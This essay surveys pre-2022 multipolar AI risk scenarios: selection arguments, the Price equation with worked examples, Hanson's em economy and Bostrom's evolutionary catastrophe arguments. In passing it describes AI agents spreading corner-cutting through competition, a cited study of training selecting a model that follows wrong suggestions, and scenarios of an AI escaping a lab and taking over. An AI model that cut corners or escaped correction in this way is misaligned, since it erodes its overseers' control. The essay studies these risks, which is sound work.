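# Multipolar AI risk scenarios before 2022 and when selection arguments returned

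## What a selection argument is and what dating its return requires

Multipolar AI risk scenarios describe how advanced AI could harm people in a world where several powerful AI systems, firms or states coexist and none controls the rest. Many of them rest on a selection argument, the claim that competition among AI systems spreads whatever traits help a system to spread, whether or not anyone wants them. Such arguments drew wide notice in 2023, when Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most successful AI agents would probably be selfish. They drew notice again in 2025, with writing on "gradual disempowerment", the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI takeover.

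The economist Robin Hanson was writing about economies of competing machine minds in the 1990s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and David Krueger all published related scenarios before 2022. People still often describe the selection arguments of 2023 and after as new. Whether those arguments were a new start or a faster continuation of earlier work depends on what counts as the same argument and what evidence would distinguish the two possibilities.

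### One system or many

The better-known worry about AI is a single-system argument, in which the danger comes from one powerful AI system with the wrong goals. In the extreme form Hendrycks sketches, a nearly all-knowing AI escapes from a laboratory and suddenly controls the world. The premises are about that one system's goals, its abilities and how fast it gained them. If its developers had given it the right goals, the danger would go away.

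A selection argument uses premises about a population to predict which variants will become common. Its proponents try to do this without knowing much about how any variant works inside, much as Darwin's followers reasoned about inheritance before anyone knew of DNA. Success with one system therefore reveals little about the population as a whole. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

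Such arguments are usually set in a world without a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined the term as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It may contain many different independent agents with conflicting aims, so a world with many AIs can still have a singleton. The concept mattered to Bostrom partly because a singleton could deliberately change which traits evolution favors.

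A multipolar scenario is one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition comes from *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The page points to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Multipolar scenarios and selection arguments often appear together, but they are different. Three AI-armed states could destroy one another in a single war, which would be a multipolar disaster without selection. Conversely, Bostrom notes that a superintelligent singleton might run evolutionary algorithms inside its own domain. An early text about many competing AIs therefore does not necessarily make a selection argument.

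### What natural selection requires

The usual test for whether natural selection applies comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals differ; different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin later reworded the last principle so that the trait, rather than fitness itself, had to be heritable. Writers on AI, including Hendrycks, call the three conditions variation, differential fitness and retention.

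The conditions for natural selection are not specific to genes. Lewontin applied them to molecules, cells, populations and species, and did not specify a mechanism of inheritance. They also do not require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, natural selection still occurs when one strain divides faster.

Competitive pressure produces natural selection only if something carries over from one round to the next, such as model weights, a prompt, a training method or a company's habits. Suppose that firms whose AI agents cut corners win more business this year, but every firm builds next year's agents from scratch, by a process unaffected by what sold well. If half the agents cut corners this year, half will do so next year. The trait does not accumulate, even if competition bankrupts some firms.

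Inheritance need not be exact. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, a philosopher's review of the standard formulations, requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than randomly chosen members of the two generations. Godfrey-Smith also holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. This answers a common first objection to AI "evolution", that the process is breeding and not nature because developers choose which systems to copy. Human choice is one of the things that can make some variants spread faster, and it protects against an unwanted trait only if the people choosing can see the trait and will give something up to avoid it.

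*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) shows all three conditions at work in a small experiment with current language models. Each run began with 20 agents selling answers to arithmetic questions, all with slightly different standing instructions. Bankrupt agents left the market, and each replacement received a mutated copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. The population developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. Blind competition produced these traits, since the agents had no opportunity to scheme or strategise. The experiment is therefore a clean demonstration of the mechanism, but a market of 20 arithmetic services provides little evidence of how strong the mechanism would be among real firms.

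What counts as an individual is less obvious for AI than for birds. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI and human populations that affect each other's growth, starts from the fact that the instances of one AI lineage share weights and infrastructure. One fault can therefore affect them all at once, and a thousand copies of a model may, for some purposes, behave like a single vulnerable organism. Selection arguments differ in whether they count copies, models, firms or states, so two texts that sound alike may be about different populations.

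### The Price equation and a worked example

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, expresses the change in a trait's average from one round to the next. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the value of the trait in one individual, and z̄ is its average in the population. Δz̄ is the change in that average over one round.
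- w is an individual's fitness, meaning the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between an individual's trait value and the average value among its successors.
- E means the average over the whole population, so E(wΔz) is the average change between individuals and their successors, with each individual weighted by its fitness.

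The first term is selection, and the second is everything else, including any change in a trait as it passes from one round to the next.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 AI agents cut corners (z = 1) and 50 do not (z = 0). In each round, users copy the corner-cutters 1.2 times on average and the others once, and the copies replace the originals. After one round there are 60 corner-cutters among 110 agents, so their share has risen from 50% to 54.5%. In the equation, w̄ is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.6 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05, which gives a rise of 0.05/1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points. The second term is zero because every copy behaves like its original. Each further round multiplies the ratio of corner-cutters to others by 1.2. After ten rounds the ratio is about 6.2 to 1, a share of about 86%, although no agent has changed its behaviour and nobody has asked for more corner-cutting.

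Now suppose developers find and correct 10% of the corner-cutting copies in each round. In the first round they turn 6 of the 60 into careful agents. Selection adds 4.5 points to the corner-cutters' share and correction removes 5.5, so the share slips to 49.1%. It then keeps falling until it levels off at 40%. At that point, 40 corner-cutters in every 100 agents produce 48 copies, and correction leaves 43.2 of them, which is again 40% of the new total of 108. To eliminate the trait, developers must push the corner-cutters' effective rate of copying below that of the careful agents. If c is the correction rate, this requires 1.2 × (1 − c) < 1, so developers must correct more than one in six corner-cutting copies.

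| Corner-cutting copies corrected per round | Share after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 71.3% | 86.1% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 40.2% |
| 20% | 43.6% | 27.9% | 18.1% | 2.0% |

At the 40% resting point, all three Lewontin conditions hold and nothing changes. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which richer individuals have more offspring but offspring tend to be poorer than their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports the view of another philosopher, Samir Okasha, that a population in this state still undergoes natural selection even though it does not evolve. On that view, the conditions are enough for selection to act, but not for the favoured trait to take over. A pessimist about AI needs the further premise that correction will be too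 weak to offset the trait's advantage. The amount of correction needed depends on the size of that advantage. If users copied corner-cutters 1.5 times per round, developers would have to correct more than one copy in three.

The equation also helps to distinguish selection arguments from the similar argument that a race makes everyone careless. Suppose every agent leaves exactly one successor, but a tenth of the careful agents' successors start cutting corners because their owners fear losing business. The share of agents that cut corners rises from 50% to 55%, slightly more than in the first example, but the selection term is zero and the whole change comes from the second term. An observer who saw only the shares before and after could not tell which process had caused the rise. The remedies differ because owners who cut corners out of fear might stop if they could trust one another to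 stop, whereas the rise in the first example did not require any owner to be afraid.

This algebra does not show that bad traits will spread. Critics of the Price equation, including the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, have called it a tautology. Frank, who had used the phrase first, agrees in the sense that the equation re-expresses total change in another form. By itself, it cannot predict how a population will change over many rounds. The 86% in the example assumes that the advantage stays at 1.2 for ten rounds, and in a real market customers, regulators and rivals could all change it. Any selection argument about AI therefore depends on its reasons for thinking that the covariance is positive, that it will stay positive and that correction will not cancel it.

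A text that uses the equation isn't necessarily multipolar, either. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived it for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes a language model's rewarded answers more likely. Their population is one model's possible answers. They trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test set. Training had selected for a trait that nobody rewarded, but this happened inside a single system, so a proponent of the single-system argument could cite it just as readily.

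### Telling a break from an acceleration

"Acceleration" here means that the arguments made after 2022 have the same essential premises and conclusion as arguments already in print, that their authors took them from the earlier work or contributed to it, and that attention to them was already growing before the end of 2022 and then grew faster. "Break" means that attention was flat until the end of 2022, and that either the later arguments need a premise or reach a conclusion that the earlier ones lack, or their authors arrived at them independently.

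The definitions allow mixed results. Someone in 2023 might have reinvented an argument from the 1990s without knowing of it, which would make theirs a new line of work on an old idea. An old argument might also have gone unread for years before its own authors returned to it. Four tests distinguish these possibilities.

Dating the return of a selection argument depends most on whether the later argument is the same as the earlier one. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence, since a writer can describe selection without mentioning Darwin, or cite Darwin while describing only a competitive race. The comparison has to cover each part of the argument: what the population consists of, how its members vary, what carries over between rounds, what gives some variants the advantage, which trait results, and why nobody corrects it. An early text that describes competition in which nothing carries over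 between rounds is only a forerunner of the selection argument.

Citations are the next place to look. A later author who cites an earlier text for the argument itself clearly knew of it, while a passing mention in a list of background reading is weaker evidence. The lack of a citation is even weaker evidence that an author didn't know of the text, because much of this literature consists of blog posts and forum discussions, and people in a small field pick up ideas in conversation and forget where they heard them.

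Overlap among authors can show that two selection arguments are connected when citations don't. If the same person published one in 2020 and another in 2023, the second was not an independent discovery, even if it doesn't cite the first. Shared co-authors and people thanked for comments are also some evidence of a connection, though in a field this small some overlap would occur by chance.

The last test, and the easiest to get wrong, is whether attention to selection arguments was already rising before the end of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and interest in nearly every question about AI rose afterwards. A count of posts or citations would therefore show a jump for selection arguments even if their share of all writing on AI risk had stayed the same. That share is the better measure, and it has to cover several years before the release, because a single low year followed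 by a high one fits a sudden break and the acceleration of an earlier rise equally well.

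## Hanson's economy of copied minds, 1994 to 2016

Robin Hanson's economy of copied human minds predates the other scenarios by most of a decade, and it meets all three Lewontin conditions literally. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if engineers could run a copy of a human brain on a computer before anyone knew how to write human-level AI from scratch. He had worked in AI research for nine years and suspected that designing a mind was among the hardest tasks possible. Copying one would take less understanding, because engineers would need only a good model of small parts, such as brain cells, and a scan of how those parts connect in one person's head. They could then run the combined model as software, much as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works.

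Hanson first called such a copy an upload. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) renamed it an emulation, or "em", and described how billions of ems would live and work. No single machine takes over in either text. Hanson thought a sudden takeover by one AI very unlikely, and had argued this in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### From copying to falling wages

The 1994 article follows a contract lawyer who has become an upload and does not care whether more people like her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether its wages will cover some minimum standard of living. The copy is already fully trained, so it can start earning at once. It could even start out in debt for its hardware, as long as its wages after repayments still covered that minimum. The same reasoning applies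 to each further copy, so copying continues until the wage has dropped to her minimum.

Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves, but Hanson's argument needs only a few who agree, provided they don't conspire to keep wages up. Pay for contract lawyers, for example, then falls to about the lowest wage that any one of these uploads will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of the profession. In trades where no upload has experience, uploads can borrow money to learn the job and then copy the trained version.

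Hanson later told Gizmodo that an em's wage would equal the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

As an invented example, suppose clients spend $10 billion a year on contract law whatever the price. Human lawyers earn $100,000 a year, so there is work for 100,000 of them. Hardware for one em costs $8,000 a year. Training costs $1 million and lasts for a 20-year career. That is $50,000 a year for a single em but only $50 a year each for 1,000 copies, so the table ignores it. Three lawyers become ems, one after another.

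| Em | Hardware per year | Extra income the em insists on | Work done per year (human lawyer = 1) | Lowest acceptable price for one lawyer-year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $8,000 | $4,000 | 1 | $12,000 |
| Ben | $8,000 | $1,000 | 1 | $9,000 |
| Cho | $8,000 | $4,000 | 1.5 | $8,000 |

If Ann's copies compete freely, the price falls to $12,000 and the market employs about 833,000 Anns. Ben then undercuts her at $9,000, where there is work for 1.1 million Bens and nobody has a reason to make another Ann. Cho wants the same pay as Ann but does 50% more work on the same hardware, so she can charge $8,000 for a lawyer-year and still earn $12,000. At that price, Ben's pay covers only his hardware. The market ends up with about 833,000 Chos, and a human lawyer earns $8,000 for a year's work.

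Hanson expected both Ben's modest wants and Cho's higher productivity to help their copies spread. He estimated that by the time 1,000 people had become ems and engineers had found 1,000 useful ways to adjust them, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. The extra pay for skill would mostly disappear, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson concluded that an em economy would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours, since lawyers would no longer cost more.

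### What competition selects for

Supply and demand alone would lower wages to the least that any em would accept. If people's values stayed fixed, Hanson wrote, wages would stop falling there, because few people who would make productive uploads are willing to work for bare subsistence. But he expected selection to change the population's values, because copies inherit them.

Hanson cited *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, a 1990 article by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, for the general principle. If children inherit their parents' values, after enough generations the common values will be those that support the largest population and the fastest growth that technology allows. This process is slow among biological humans, and the world changes before it gets far. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build hardware for them. Their copies would also inherit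 values far more reliably than children do, so culture would have less room to counteract this selection.

Ems meet each of Lewontin's conditions. They differ in ability and in the lowest wage they will accept. A new copy has exactly the same memories, skills and habits as its original. Ems whose copies earn back their cost attract more loans and job offers, so they are copied more. Investors speed this up by looking for capable people with what Hanson called "the most extreme and pliable values", because those people are the most likely to repay their loans.

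The second term of the Price equation starts near zero because copying itself changes nothing. Selection is therefore fast, but it also soon uses up the differences among the people who first became ems. After that, Hanson noted, values could evolve only as fast as they drifted with age or adjusted to extreme circumstances. Drugs, or their software equivalent, might produce new variants sooner.

Hanson expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever gave a lineage the best long-term return on its money, which is different from a simple urge to multiply. Uploads who copied themselves wildly because they liked having copies would be numerous for a while, then run out of funds. Those who were reluctant to copy themselves would also lose ground, and habits that cost money without adding to productivity would fade.

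Attitudes to death would also change. Some jobs are worth doing only if the copy that does them can be switched off afterwards. Many people would refuse such jobs, but others would see the copy's end as no worse than forgetting a party because they had been drunk. Hanson expected selection to favour the second group. In the 2016 book, most work is done by "spurs", copies that ems make at the start of a working day and end or retire when it is over. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, so an em who refused to make them would be at a large disadvantage.

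The typical em in Hanson's book is a workaholic who works perhaps 12 hours a day, as the em experiences time. Ems also tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, married, religious and good at getting up early, because Hanson thinks such people are more productive. In a critique on Econlib (2016), Caplan accepted the mechanism of copying and competition but argued that employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workers with almost no personal life. He concluded that most of Hanson's detail about em society was close to the opposite of what would happen. They disagreed about what employers would pay for, which the selection argument cannot settle.

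Hanson argued in 1994 that restricting copying would not stop the process without a world government or strong agreements among states, because some country would allow uploads anyway. Even under a world government, he added, people might copy minds in secret. In 2016 he still thought that strong global coordination could prevent the outcome, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage.

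### What happens to ordinary people

Ordinary humans in this scenario can no longer earn a living, but they keep their property. They own everything the em economy grows from, and that economy might double every few weeks, so their wealth rises fast even as their share of the world's total falls. Hanson compares them to retirees, whom workers today rarely kill or rob. People with only their labour to sell would fare worse. In 1994 he advised readers to move into shares and property, and even to look for ways to sell part of their future wages. He preferred taxing uploads and compensating the losers to banning uploads, though he admitted that politicians had often failed to find such bargains.

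Hanson argued that incentives would lead ems to leave humans alone. He wrote that short people could in principle rise up tonight and kill the tall, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Ems who lived under the same laws and used the same banks as humans would have similar reasons not to attack them. He therefore warned against segregating ems or treating them as property.

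Caplan objected that this is not reassuring, because ems would experience millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in one human year would be about 40%. That figure corresponds to 100 generations, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39%. It assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, but a legal order that had lasted for 50 generations might be sturdier than a new one. Still, Hanson's own argument gives another reason to doubt that human property would be safe. If competition removes whatever is unprofitable, ems will respect human property only while doing so is profitable or enforced.

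Hanson doesn't present any of this as a catastrophe, mainly because he counts ems as people and as our descendants. Most of them would think their lives worth living. They would earn little more than their upkeep, but they need not suffer hunger, illness or physical exhaustion. A very large number of such lives is a good outcome by a utilitarian standard. He also argues that farmers' lives would have appalled foragers and that ours would appall farmers, so our dislike of em life is weak evidence against it. He wanted to forecast before judging because he thought people cannot usefully steer the future without knowing where it is heading.

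Hanson argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain to motivate workers, which suggests that it works badly. Caplan disputed this on Econlib, replying that free workers would quit if employers hurt them, whereas regimes with slave labour used pain freely. He added that fear worked on skilled people too, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were strongly motivated because they expected to be executed if they did not deliver a bomb in time. In his book, Hanson accepts that em slavery is possible but argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from it. That would weaken the motive for owning ems, but it would not protect ems who were already owned.

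### Selection among space colonisers

Between the article and the book, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applied the same reasoning to settlers spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards new stars. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. If colonists at the leading edge can increase in number and still keep up with it, some of their descendants can trade a little of that growth for speed, pull ahead, and become the new leading edge. This continues until no growth is left to trade. At that point, on average, only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony. Settlers at the frontier then travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever the first settlers wanted.

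The argument needs colonies that differ, make their own decisions and pass through many generations. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged the last requirement. Settlers who travel very far in each hop go through few generations, so the paper allows that competition might lead them to different strategies.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, raised a more general difficulty on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium in 2012. He imagined "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives, competing with "Locusts", who want only to expand, and asked how large the Locusts' advantage would be. The Eudaimonians may lose very little if they can expand first and create happy lives later. Selection acts on what agents do, so agents who understand the competition can keep an unusual goal by behaving like their rivals until they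 are safe.

### Alexander's ascended economy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought Hanson had not taken his argument far enough. In *Book Review*, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2016, he accepted that competition would reshape ems and asked why it would leave them recognisably human. Hanson had suggested that ems might suppress their sexuality. Alexander expected employers to go much further, giving ems the software equivalent of permanent stimulants and directly controlling the parts of the brain that produce reward. An em might then be unable to think about anything except its task.

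He described an economy with no people in it as the extreme end of this process, and traced the idea to his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, and each step raises profits. An automated fund then buys its shares. Its customers change too, until the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could build mines, factories and even spacecraft without serving anyone.

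Alexander found a gap in the idea in a follow-up Slate Star Codex post, *Ascended Economy?*. The first companies have to sell to people, and later companies sell to those companies, so demand should always lead back to humans, as should ownership. He could see people dropping out only by accident. A long chain of suppliers might form in which each served the next slightly wrongly. Or two firms might form a closed loop, with one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to produce steel, each accepting the other's product as payment.

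Alexander added that one such loop might be enough. The scenario could become a selection argument at this point, though he did not spell this out. The battery company changes because its owners keep making profitable decisions, and that kind of change belongs to the second term of the Price equation. A loop that reinvested everything it made would instead grow faster than firms that paid out profits to human owners, and its rules would carry over from year to year because they were software. Critch's "production web" of 2021 is a similar network of companies.

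In 2016, Alexander described a multipolar scenario, the ascended economy, in detail but did not expect it to happen. He thought a single superintelligent system would probably emerge suddenly from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

Hanson replied to the review in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that human habits of mind exist because they helped our ancestors compete, and that adapting them would usually work better than removing them. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and people who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who also look after their relationships and office politics. He also rejected the idea that a life devoted to work has no value, and pointed out that Alexander, who had a demanding full-time job and also wrote long essays, was the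 kind of person an em economy would copy.

This is a good answer for the early em era, and Hanson said he was offering no long-term assurances. A commenter on the post explained that the early era might be short because engineers need to improve only one em slightly for its copies to take over an industry. In the lawyers' example, a version of Cho that ran on 10% less hardware could charge about $7,470 for a lawyer-year, and the original Cho would lose the market.

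Alexander had also doubted that emulations would come before AI, since engineers built aircraft without copying how birds fly. He was right about the order, as companies now sell the work of language models and nobody has emulated a human brain. The wage argument still applies, because an AI model is also software that its owner can copy. Epoch AI, a research group, has since argued that artificial general intelligence could push human wages below subsistence, though its argument relies on diminishing returns rather than on the spread of any trait. Hanson's reassurance about welfare no longer follows, because it depended on the workers being copies of people.

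### Later work that builds on Hanson

In 2024 Hanson turned to human culture and worried about too little selection. The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains the argument of a talk he gave that year. Competition between whole cultures used to weed out harmful norms, but the world now has far fewer distinct cultures, and war and famine destroy fewer of them. Norms still change quickly inside the cultures that remain. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), Hanson added that reason does not drive most of those changes. In the Price equation, this would be a weak selection term and a large, unguided transmission term. The essays show that Hanson kept thinking in terms of selection, but they add little to the case about AI because they are more about falling birth rates and other human troubles than about machines.

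*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The paper cites work from 2023, so it dates from 2023 or later. Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. His main future example is digital minds that copy themselves and evolve to be better at their jobs, for which he cites Hanson's book along with Bostrom and Shulman.

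Assadi argues that three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a military advantage for defenders so large that a group could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Someone who put the chance of no world government at 50%, of no strong coordination in that case at 60%, and of no defensive advantage if both are absent at 70% would have to accept a probability of at least 21%, before allowing for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. The assumption of inevitability is the weak point, because competition might continue without changing much that people care about, and then the true figure could be lower.

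Assadi lists the few texts that treat evolutionary futures at length, singles out Hanson's, and thanks Hanson for comments. Judging by citations and personal contact, the paper continues that earlier line of work. But Assadi also notes, as a point against it, that the exact copying that makes selection so fast among Hanson's ems could let AI systems preserve a fixed set of goals indefinitely, and their operators could restore an earlier version if the goals began to drift.

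## Bostrom on evolution without a singleton, 2002 to 2014

Hanson counted ems as people, so an economy full of them did not trouble him much. Bostrom started from the same economy of copied minds but worried that competition would remove whatever made the copies matter morally. He described this worry in a 2002 survey of catastrophes, a 2004 essay and one chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which many readers remember instead for its scenario of a single machine taking over.

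### Evolution as a slow catastrophe

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He sorted such risks into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never reaches a much more advanced stage. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation arises and then slowly evolves until the things we value are gone or nearly gone.

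The list includes a badly programmed superintelligence twice, as a bang and as a shriek, and the erosion of human values by evolution as a whimper. One paper therefore contained both the single-system argument and the selection argument 20 years before ChatGPT. Bostrom thought only one other whimper, conquest by aliens, had a significant probability, and he was content to leave that to later generations. Evolution worried him more, because choices made soon might start a process that nobody could stop later.

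An appendix gives the reasoning in eleven steps, which Bostrom offered as a suggestive narrative, not a proof. Like Hanson, he relied on how fast software minds could copy themselves. Some would spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything unproductive, and would lose ground to agents that spent everything on growth. Play evolved in our ancestors because it was useful, but the useful activities of the future may be ones that nobody enjoys, or that involve no consciousness.

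One of the steps goes beyond selection. Bostrom noted that agents who foresee the competition can change themselves at once instead of waiting to lose. This belongs to the second term of the Price equation, because the agents change rather than being replaced. It would speed up the process, but the same foresight also gives some reason for hope, since agents who can predict the outcome can try to agree on a way to avoid it.

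The fuller essay of 2004 mostly dates from the same period. Michael Wilson (2004), in a mailing-list message titled *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, quoted Bostrom's remark that the essay had lain half-written since 2001. In the essay, Bostrom cited Hanson's 1994 article on uploads and his 1998 paper on space colonisers. He also thanked Hanson for comments on both the survey and the essay. The citations and personal contact show that Bostrom was continuing Hanson's work.

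### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, used the word "eudaemonic" for agents that keep consciousness and unprofitable interests. He described two ways they might lose. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised services until no conscious mind is left. In the other, agents stay conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. He wanted to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to go on improving things, and said that we have no strong reason to think the bad outcomes are the default or that they are not.

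He also distinguished two possible outcomes for eudaemonic agents. They might lose their property until they die out, or they might keep it and grow, but more slowly than others. In an invented example, two powers start out equally rich. One spends part of its income on art and leisure and grows by 2% a year. The other spends nothing on them and grows by 3%. After 100 years the first power has 27% of their combined wealth. After 500 years it has less than 1%, although it is about 20,000 times as rich as when it started.

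In 2002 Bostrom wrote that falling behind might or might not count as an existential catastrophe, depending on how much potential was wasted. In 2004 he called it a disaster, because the faster growers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live need not agree, since the people in the example could be living very well.

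One way to protect eudaemonic agents is to stop their competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes and checks on every copy could nearly eliminate accidental changes, and Assadi later cited such exact copying as a reason to think AI systems might keep their goals indefinitely. Bostrom had already argued that new traits also come from learning, enhancement and the recombination of parts, whose effects nobody can fully predict. An upload might guard against this by giving a copy of its earlier self the power to reverse unwelcome changes. But some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, so the unwanted variants are already in the starting population. That point is strong for uploads but weaker for designed AI systems, because developers choose the starting population of AIs.

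Instead of a ban, a government could change what competition rewards by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. This would cost less than a ban, since outsourcing would continue where it was most useful. Bostrom doubted that markets alone would protect eudaemonic minds. Powerful competitors might steal from them or get laws passed in their own favour, and the values of eudaemonic agents might drift over long periods. The survival of eudaemonic life is also a public good, so even if a million people wanted it, each could leave the others to pay for it.

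A single country cannot solve the problem by taxing its own citizens. If its rivals have no such tax, their economies grow faster, and the selection it stopped at home starts again among countries. The country then becomes less important or gives up the tax, perhaps as soon as it foresees its decline. A singleton can keep the tax because it has no rivals.

Bostrom claimed that only a singleton could control evolution, but he defined the term broadly enough to include a stable alliance or a self-enforcing moral code, so his claim is close to saying that only effective worldwide coordination would work. He admitted that a singleton might also make permanent global oppression more likely, and left open what anyone should do about it now. Some later writing on AI is less cautious. *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023) presents a single aligned AI as the ideal way to keep evolution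 from acting on AI populations, and a small number of foundation models as the next best.

### From horses to digital workers

Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, on multipolar scenarios, starts with economics and then turns to evolution. *Superintelligence 17*, a January 2015 guide to the first part of the chapter for an online reading group, lists the starting conditions: the rapid arrival of cheap machine substitutes for human workers, little regulation, and strong property rights. Bostrom thought that a world of many powerful AIs might come about by itself, or that people might choose it for safety.

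Bostrom compared human workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more useful before cars and tractors replaced them. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor. The number of horses in the country had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Bostrom expected machines to raise human wages while they helped people work, and then to push wages down to about the cost of a machine that could replace a worker, as in Hanson's economy.

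The reading group's guide also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought smart machines would always complement human workers. The rich would employ other people as coaches, companions and servants, and comparative advantage would preserve gains from trade. Comparative advantage means that people will have something to sell, but it does not guarantee that they will earn enough to buy food. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, such as customers who pay extra for handmade goods.

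Unlike horses, people can own capital, which earns all the income in this scenario. As in Hanson's scenario, owners grow rich and everyone else needs charity or redistribution. Population growth could then use up the gains. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) had explained that Malthus's predictions failed because economies grew faster, and populations more slowly, than he expected. The world economy had grown by about 3% a year over three decades, while population growth had slowed to just over 1%. Software minds that copy themselves quickly could reverse this. If every new mind received a share of some common fund, the minds most inclined to copy themselves would multiply fastest until resources ran short. Even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light could not gain resources fast enough to keep up with exponential population growth.

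Bostrom's solution is to make parents provide for their offspring from their own wealth. A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next session, proposed a constitution based on this idea. All the copies of one person would form a "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes and one basic income, so making more copies would not increase anyone's claim on the rest of society. Other participants replied that units that spent everything on competing could attack the rest by force, by hacking or through politics, unless some power had authority over them all. Such a power would be a singleton, so this attempt to do without one supports Bostrom's conclusion.

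In the Malthusian outcome, most humans might live off tiny savings, unable to afford the medicines and entertainments around them. The guide's author thought this unlikely, because people with some capital would do well unless they had very many children or others took their capital.

The digital workers might matter more than the humans because there would be far more of them. Employers would often use short-lived copies, like Hanson's spurs, and would favour workers who liked to serve. Bostrom was unsure whether such workers would be happy. Selection for enthusiasm would help, as would the absence of illness and injury, but happiness might not make anyone work harder. In the reading group's discussion, Hanson objected that a low wage is nothing like slavery and that digital workers could live in luxurious surroundings. Another participant answered that they could only if the luxury did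 not distract them from work.

### The unconscious outsourcers

Bostrom imagined an upload that pays an arithmetic company to do its accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and runs its life. Reconstructed as numbered premises, the argument is:

1. Engineers will be able to separate the abilities of a mind into modules, copy them and recombine them.
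2. Hiring a specialised module will often cost less than keeping the same ability oneself.
3. Minds that outsource more will earn more and spread, and their successors will keep the habit.
4. The most efficient groupings of modules will not resemble human minds.
5. Those groupings will not be conscious, because consciousness is costly or because their work does not require it.
6. Nobody will hold the process back.
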